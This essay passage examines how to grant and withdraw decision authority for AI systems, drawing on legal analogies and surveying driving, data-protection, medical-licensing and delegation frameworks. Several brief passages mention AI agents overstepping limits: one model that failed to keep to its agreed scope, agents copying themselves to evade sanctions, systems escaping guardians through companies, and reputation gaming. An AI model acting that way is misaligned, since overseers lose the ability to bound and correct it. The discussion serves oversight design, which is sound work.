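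Many of the legal rules for minors fit AI systems badly. In New York, where people are minors until they turn 18, GPT-4, released in 2023, would remain a minor until 2041, long after most people had stopped using it. State law generally forbids employing children under 14, so a developer could not put a new model to work for 14 years. Parents must provide food, clothing and shelter, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the equivalents for an AI system were electricity and computing time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn more generally that human norms will not always suit digital minds, because their natures may be so different from ours.

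The rules on parents' liability are more promising. In *Nolechek v. Gesuale* (1978), a father let his 16-year-old son ride a motorcycle without a licence, and the boy died when he hit a steel cable. New York's highest court held that parents have a duty to protect other people from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument, especially if they know about that use and can control it. A developer that gave a digital minor control of an industrial robot would owe a similar duty to the people working nearby.

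A guardian must also act for the ward's benefit. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this role with that of an owner, who may usually sell or destroy what she owns. A developer that makes its money from the ward's labour has a conflict of interest as guardian, as OpenMind had with Emma. An independent guardian would avoid this conflict, but she would still be the wrong person to supervise the system on behalf of the hospital's patients, because their interests might differ from the system's.

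An AI system treated as a minor might also escape its guardian's control by owning companies. Martin (2025), in *Legal Personhood*, explores whether digital minds could claim "legal personhood by proxy" this way. If they could, any limits on a digital minor would have to cover its companies too. Treating AI systems as minors makes some sense if they have interests. Otherwise, the status would protect nobody except perhaps the developer, which might try to use it to cancel the system's contracts.

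### What carries over from minors

Separate thresholds for separate matters are even more important for AI systems than for young people, because an AI system's ability in one area is such a poor guide to its ability in others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and suggests that a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. Granting authority on that basis would be like setting a general age of majority, and too crude for most roles, since a hospital doesn't let people allocate beds just because they are above average on all ten.

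Prunty and colleagues instead surveyed 410 employees about which abilities their work required, then weighted each AI system's abilities by their importance to a task. But a weighted average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose reading records has 90 per cent of the weight in a task and noticing a patient's distress has 10 per cent. A system that scores 5 out of 5 for records and 0 for distress gets 4.5 overall, although it will miss every patient in distress. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system reaches a required level, and they recommend following them with a pilot, which they compare to a new employee's probation.

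A trial of an AI system can work like a graduated driving licence. A shop could let its system settle claims of up to £50, raise the limit to £200 after 300 checked claims without a mistake, and lower it again whenever the supplier changes the model. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) instead recommends full autonomy for low-risk routine work, human supervision for moderate-risk tasks, and only a supporting role in high-risk ones such as robotic surgery. Under this scheme a system never earns more authority, and the scheme assumes that people decide better when the risk is high.

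Someone also has to answer for the system while it learns and afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that links each AI agent to an identified legal person and lets others verify the link without learning who that person is. But an agent's owner, like a child's guardian, can die or disappear. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and does harm years after its owner's death. They suggest adapting the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, which also limited the owner's liability. If an agent's owner had to deposit such a fund before starting it, victims could collect from the fund even after the owner died or disappeared. Victims could not collect more than the fund held, so the required deposit would have to increase with the harm the agent could do.

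A dangerous driver banned by a court can't return the next day as somebody else, but Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. A ban on an agent therefore has to cover its copies, and perhaps put the operator's new agents on probation. An adult driver can also insist on proof before she loses her licence, whereas a hospital may suspend its bed system on suspicion alone. The hospital should still list in advance the events that must end the system's authority, such as a false report or an action outside its scope, because a busy manager can easily find a reason to keep a convenient system running.

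### Trustees, officers and professionals

A child who comes of age gains authority mainly over her own affairs, whereas the bed system and the refund system decide for other people. The law treats even children differently when they act for someone else. A 12-year-old can't bind herself to most contracts, but if her mother sends her to order a cake, her mother has to pay for it. The girl's authority comes from her mother, and her immaturity is mainly a reason for her mother to be careful about sending her.

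*Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law of agency to analyse AI systems. It reports an apparent consensus that these systems cannot legally be agents, and quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that the agency relationship presumes some responsibility on the agent's part. So comparisons with human agents can suggest how to arrange an AI system's authority, but they don't settle its legal position. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, argues that the law should place AI systems on a continuum between tools and people, which would let the law borrow from several human roles.

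A trustee is a good model of loyalty because she is not allowed to profit from her position. But she legally owns the trust's property, and the people she serves often have to go to court to remove her, which makes her a poor model of control. Solum's artificial trustee would therefore have more independence than most organisations should want to give an AI system.

A company officer, such as a head of purchasing, is a closer comparison than a minor. The company gives her authority over specified matters, can end that authority, and answers for what she does within it. *Tool or Colleague?* notes that Solum rejected an analogy between AI and the company itself, because companies still seemed to him to depend on human beings. The comparison with an officer avoids this objection, since people remain in charge of the company and the AI holds only one post in it.

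But companies may appoint almost anyone as an officer. That is acceptable when a shop risks its own money on refunds, but much less so when a hospital's choice puts patients at risk. An outside body tests a licensed professional, restricts her to one field and can revoke her license. An AI system lacks her personal responsibility, including the duty to refuse an improper order even if she loses her job for it. The best arrangement for the bed system therefore combines the two models. The hospital would appoint the system, limit its authority, answer for it and dismiss it when necessary, as with an officer, but an independent examiner would first decide whether the hospital could appoint it, as with a professional.

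## Tests that laws, developers and researchers have set

Britain is setting up a scheme for self-driving cars in which an outside examiner approves the machine and a company is responsible for it. Much the same arrangement would suit the bed system. Most existing tests are cruder. Many forbid an AI system to decide certain matters alone, however well it decides, and only a few let its authority grow as evidence accumulates.

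### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that passes the "self-driving test". To pass, it must be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. Authorisation therefore lets the vehicle make driving decisions without supervision.

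Driving legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister must draw up safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The two aims use different benchmarks. Suppose careful and competent drivers have 2 serious crashes in every 10 million miles, average drivers have 4, and a new vehicle has 3. The vehicle falls short of the first aim, although replacing average drivers with it would prevent a quarter of their serious crashes. A vehicle could also meet the first aim but miss the second, for instance if cheap driverless taxis drew passengers from trains and put more cars on the road.

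The government deliberately chose the higher standard, promising in its press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) that self-driving vehicles will have to be safer than the average driver. Lobel would presumably object that people will die unnecessarily in every year spent waiting for the better vehicle. The best reply is that nobody will know the true crash rate when the minister has to decide, so a margin protects the public if the estimate is too low.

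The UK government published ten draft safety principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), all listed in the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. Under these principles, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, recognise their own limits, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The last of these matters because a vehicle could lower the total number of crashes while hitting more cyclists. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government decided that explainability did not need its own principle.

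The principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets, a choice that the technology trade association techUK welcomed in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. A limit on crashes would be a clear standard, but deaths are too rare to count before a vehicle goes on sale, as Kalra and Paddock showed. An examiner can watch a vehicle approach a school crossing a thousand times in a week, but the result depends more on the examiner's judgement of what counts as careful.

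Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, so a car might be authorised for motorways but not villages. It must also name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", with a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle up to standard. With some exceptions, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. If the rules require the car to be able to issue a takeover request, it must give her enough time to prepare and remain safe if she does nothing. These rules protect her from becoming the kind of scapegoat that Elish described.

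Withdrawing authority is much easier than granting it. The minister may suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while making enquiries, and may withdraw it without the company's consent after a single traffic infraction.

No vehicle can receive this authority yet, because the minister may not authorise any until Parliament has approved the principles and they have taken effect. In October 2026 techUK expected a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) anticipates broader use of approved vehicles from 2027.

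### Germany's ban on automated discretion

German administrative law bases its test on the type of decision rather than the machine that makes it. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision fully automatically if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor any margin of judgement. For example, a computer may work out a fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight, if a statute allows it, but it may not decide whether a café can put tables on the pavement where the law leaves officials to weigh the café's trade against the neighbours' sleep.

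The test does not depend on accuracy, so a system would fail it even if it weighed trade against sleep better than any official. The rule is close to the strict reading of Moor's limit, because exercising discretion usually means ranking one good above another, and the rule leaves that ranking to officials who can be held accountable for it.

However, lawmakers can change which decisions may be automated by rewriting the law. If a city replaced the official's discretion with a rule that any café may have four tables where the pavement is three metres wide, a computer could apply it, but the decision would not necessarily be better, because the rule takes no account of the blind neighbour who walks that way every morning.

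German tax law partly addresses such cases. Tax offices may assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at them. Taxpayers, who know what is unusual about their own affairs, can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field that the return provides for this purpose. They do not have to prove first that the computer would get the assessment wrong.

### Rights to a human decision in Europe and California

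Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The test is based on accountability and consent and, like the German one, does not measure how often the system is right.

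In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the rubber-stamping loophole that Green had described. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority.

Britain loosened its own version in 2025 with a law that allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The law keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a shop could more easily let a system settle refund claims than a hospital could let one allocate beds.

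In 2026, California adopted a ban covering one kind of decision, barring employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Dismissal is a plausible first decision to restrict, because a worker can lose her home before any appeal is heard. But the protection depends on how well a person reviews each case, and a manager with as little time for each dismissal as the hurried refund clerk had for each payment would prevent few mistakes.

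Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. In effect, most of these systems may act without prior human approval, as long as people can override them. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

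Article 14's weakness is that it relies on overseers' awareness of automation bias. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan showed that awareness doesn't cure the bias. A provider could meet the article more convincingly by showing how many planted errors its overseers catch. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

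### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

Governments have been firmest in refusing to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. These are political commitments, not treaties, and no inspectors verify compliance.

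The earlier commitment is wider in that it covers the information that leads to a decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an attack can do little more than accept or reject what a warning system reports. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a satellite system's report of five American missiles to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He helped because he knew something the system did not take into account, and he would have been much less useful if his only job had been to press a button.

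A ban on automated decisions is easier to defend for nuclear launches than for job dismissals. No system could build up a record of correct launch decisions, a wrong launch could not be undone, and the delay from involving a person is useful when a warning may still prove false. One can consider the risk of an undetected fault shared across systems too great without showing that generals judge better than computers on average.

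### Licensing AI to practise medicine

Some proposals in the United States would license AI systems to make decisions rather than forbid them to. A bill that Congressman David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked whether it was time to license clinical AI in the way human clinicians are licensed. A licence suits a system with several tasks better than approval as a medical device for one purpose, because it can define a scope of practice, require supervision at first and allow for discipline later.

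Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions as an experiment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days (TechTarget), but it has no authority to prescribe a drug for the first time (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents renewals as routine work that follows guidelines and slows clinics down.

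According to Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Doctronic did not receive a licence. The contract covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Such arrangements last one to three years, so the authority expires unless someone renews it.

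Authority under the scheme comes in stages. Under the plan at launch, doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system issued later ones alone. If all 250 were right, that would show an error rate below about 1.2 per cent for that class. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

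Out of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed about 72, and the doctors would have objected to 6 or 7 of those renewals. That seems too many for a system about to work unsupervised, though an objection doesn't prove that the system was wrong. As with MYCIN, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same request. It could also make the system look better than it is, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and a doctor who sees a recommendation first may be too ready to accept it. A better trial would have independent doctors decide the same requests without seeing the system's answer. The state has begun an independent review.

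The dispute over the trial is partly about who should have approved it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps decide who may practise medicine in the state, complained in April that it learned of the agreement only after the parties made it. Medical Economics reported that the clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided. Good results would not resolve that complaint, because it concerns who examined the system. A licensing board would have asked about accuracy too, but the state's AI policy office is a less convincing examiner because it exists partly to encourage new uses of AI.

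Critics also doubt that the system has the information it needs. One, quoted by Drug Topics (2026), observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the system cannot. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records, and weighed the advantages of access against the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, because if many doctors renew lisinopril without a fresh reading, the lack of one is a reason to improve all renewals, not only those by AI. But doctors who already know a patient may have noticed something at her last visit that no questionnaire would reveal.

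### What developers say they will allow

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to widen the range of actions that AI systems may take on their own, step by step, as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so now wherever possible. Meanwhile, it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, although Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong.

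The main criterion here is close to fidelity to mandate. Capability does not help a model meet it if people cannot tell what the model is disposed to do. The distinction between revocable and irrevocable power is sound. A company that wrongly trusts a model with refunds can withdraw that authority, but after an irrevocable grant nobody would have the power to correct the mistake. The text sets no threshold, however, and Anthropic, which earns money from models that can do more unattended, itself judges whether its trust has grown. The Integrity Institute's complaint about missing accountability therefore applies to widening Claude's authority as well as to the discretion Claude already has.

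OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, the Model Spec, deals more with individual grants of authority. A model working autonomously should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects and costs it may cause, and the points at which it must check with a person. The scope also has a time limit, after which the model must stop unless an authorised person renews it. This is a useful default because authority lapses even if everyone forgets about it. The default works only if the model respects the scope, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in this respect.

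Google's closest equivalent is probably a research paper rather than a policy, the work of three authors at its laboratory Google DeepMind.

### Authority that rises and falls with a record

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for a future economy in which people and AI agents delegate tasks to one another. Delegators may hand over only tasks whose results they can check. If a task is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the delegator splits it into smaller pieces until they can check each one ("contract-first decomposition"). For example, a shop could verify "refund every parcel that the courier lost" more easily than "keep customers happy".

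The agent then receives authority in proportion to its record. A new agent works under spending limits and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. An agent may hold standing permissions for low-stakes work, but for high-stakes work it gets access only when the task requires it and only until the task ends, and sometimes a person must approve first. If it passes part of the job to another agent, it may pass on only the permissions that part requires. If its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system immediately cancels its permissions and those of the agents working under it.

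Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can build a misleading reputation by accepting only easy tasks. An agent that completed 990 simple refunds correctly but got 5 out of 10 disputed ones wrong would have an overall record of 99.5 per cent, despite failing half the cases that need judgement. The researchers suggest separate credentials for separate skills, which the unevenness of AI abilities also calls for elsewhere.

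A customer also cannot supervise every agent in a long chain of delegation, where their assistant may hire an agent that hires another. The framework places "liability firebreaks" along the chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the customer for fresh authority. Current agents own nothing, so accepting liability would have to mean that the agent's operator pays. The framework also includes a mechanism that could help, in which the agent deposits money before it starts and forfeits it if the client successfully challenges the work.

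Markets may also reward agents that skip expensive checks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "safety floors", which are mandatory verification steps for tasks such as payments or handling health data. They would also assign people some work that an agent could do, so that people keep their skills. The design is untested, and much of it depends on registries, contracts and reputations that do not yet exist at the scale it needs.

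### Deciding whether to build an agent at all

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose a simpler test, suited to a hospital planning a single system. The team first writes an "Agency Justification Record" explaining why it needs an agent instead of an ordinary program. The case is strong if most of six conditions hold: the steps cannot be set in advance, the information is unstructured, the work involves acting in several other systems, people can check progress, the team can limit the harm, and the agent would beat the present arrangement by an amount stated beforehand. Some findings rule out an agent regardless of the other conditions, such as an outcome that nobody can verify or actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

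In their two examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes and one that comments on programmers' code fails, although the code reviewer is far less dangerous. It fails because an ordinary language-model tool could review the code just as well, so the extra autonomy would bring no benefit. The team behind the discharge agent must commit in advance to cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patients. This is good discipline, but 90 patients is a small sample. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3.3 per cent.

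If the agent passes, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy that sorts its actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Rule | Discharge agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts without review | Reads the chart and compares lists of medicines |
| Advisory | Proposes, and a person approves | Drafts discharge instructions |
| Prohibited | Never acts, whatever the instructions | Signs discharge orders or changes standing medication orders |

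A discharge agent can pass a test that excludes high-stakes actions because the tiered policy removes those actions from its control. The policy must also specify when the agent has to give up, because leaving this out in effect tells the agent to keep trying. Such persistence contributed to the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra. A new version of the underlying model must pass tests at the boundaries between tiers as well as tests of accuracy. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it on real systems.

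### Evidence, levels and certificates

Zhu and Cai propose a more general criterion, "justified delegation". It covers the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent enough, respects the limits of its authority, leaves evidence of its actions and any side effects, and returns to a safe state when something it relied on turns out to be false. They offer this as a way of thinking about authority, not as a certificate. Under this criterion, a more capable agent may deserve less authority than a weaker one if people find its actions harder to verify. They also want each permission to name the resource, the operation, the limits and an expiry date, since an instruction like "handle my travel" sets no spending limit.

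Other proposals set requirements for each level of autonomy. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. It is right to raise both, because an agent that passes 99 of 100 scenarios could still fail almost 5 per cent of the time, whereas one that passes 990 of 1,000 probably fails less than 2 per cent of the time. But autonomy is a poor measure of risk. An agent that pays £40 refunds unsupervised has more autonomy than one that proposes drug doses for approval, but can do much less harm.

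*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the permitted level of autonomy on how much accountability an organisation will assume for the system. This gives the organisation a reason to be careful, though a reckless one may accept accountability for losses it can't pay for. The same label can also mean different things in different frameworks. An A3 agent works under human supervision in that paper, but acts alone within set limits in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues simulated a supply chain run by agents and found that greater autonomy helped firms near the start of the chain but harmed those near the customer.

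Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level of autonomy. The examiner would then run private tests. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. This addresses the risk that a developer replaces the model overnight, but it requires frequent renewals. Feng and colleagues would speed up renewals for minor changes.

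To find an agent's level, the examiner lets it work alone, then adds human help in rounds until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The result depends heavily on that rate. For example, an agent might succeed in 70 per cent of tasks alone, 85 per cent when a person approves its actions, and 95 per cent when a person also advises it. It belongs at the highest level if the required rate is 70 per cent, but two levels lower if the rate is 90 per cent. A certificate shows how independently an agent behaves, not how well it decides, so a hospital would still need evidence of competence.

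### How the tests combine criteria

Most of these tests include at least one requirement that a system must meet, however well it does on the others. German law does not let a computer exercise discretion even if it is perfectly accurate, and a company cannot get an unsafe car authorised by offering to pay for crashes. Strict requirements prevent the serious weaknesses that a weighted average can hide from being overlooked, but they can also exclude the better decision-maker. Trade-offs appear mainly in the research proposals, where an agent with a good record gets less supervision.

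Article 22, the German rule, California's ban and the nuclear commitments do not require anyone to measure competence, that is, how well the machine or the person decides. Few tests compare the system with the arrangement it would replace, although Britain's does, and so does the record that Arora and colleagues ask for. The developers' texts and the research emphasize fidelity to mandate, but laws seldom test it separately.

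No test requires the system to have a personal stake. Tomašev and colleagues come closest by proposing a deposit that an agent could forfeit, but its operator would pay it. The people affected also have little part in most of the tests, apart from the right to contest a decision under data protection law.

| Test | What it requires | Who verifies | Can strength offset weakness? | How authority ends |
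|---|---|---|---|---|
| British self-driving test | Safe and legal driving, and a fit company | Transport secretary | Not between safety, legality and the company's fitness | Suspension on suspicion, or withdrawal |
| German section 35a | Legal permission and no discretion | Lawmakers beforehand, courts afterwards | No | A court overturns the decision, or the law changes |
| GDPR Article 22 | A human part in the decision, or an exception | Regulators and courts | Accuracy cannot, but consent can lift the ban | The person contests the decision, or a regulator stops the practice |
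| EU AI Act Article 14 | Effective human oversight | Mostly the provider, under official supervision | No | An overseer stops the system, or officials remove it from the market |
| California's firing ban | A human part in the dismissal | State authorities or courts | No | AI alone never has it |
| Nuclear commitments | A human decision | Each government for itself | No | AI never has it |
| Utah's renewal trial | Agreement with doctors, and a contract | State office, using the company's data so far | Not stated as a general rule | The contract expires, or the company breaks it |
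| Anthropic's constitution | Trust in the model's values and behaviour | Anthropic | Capability cannot replace trust | Anthropic restricts, retrains or pauses the model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An agreed scope with a time limit | Whoever sets the scope | No | The time limit passes |
| Intelligent delegation | Checkable results, proven skills and a good record | The delegator or an outside auditor | A record can reduce oversight, but not below the safety floors | Automatic cancellation |
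| Agency Justification Record, then Agentic Delegation Policy | For the record, most of six conditions and no disqualifying fact; for the policy, a tier for each action and stop conditions | The team itself | Only among the record's six conditions | The policy's stop conditions, or a return to an earlier version |
| Justified delegation | Competence, limits, evidence and safe recovery | People with evidence from outside the model | No | Permissions expire or someone revokes them |
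| Autonomy certificate | Behaviour no more independent than the stated level | An outside body | It tests only one property | The model, tools or setting change |
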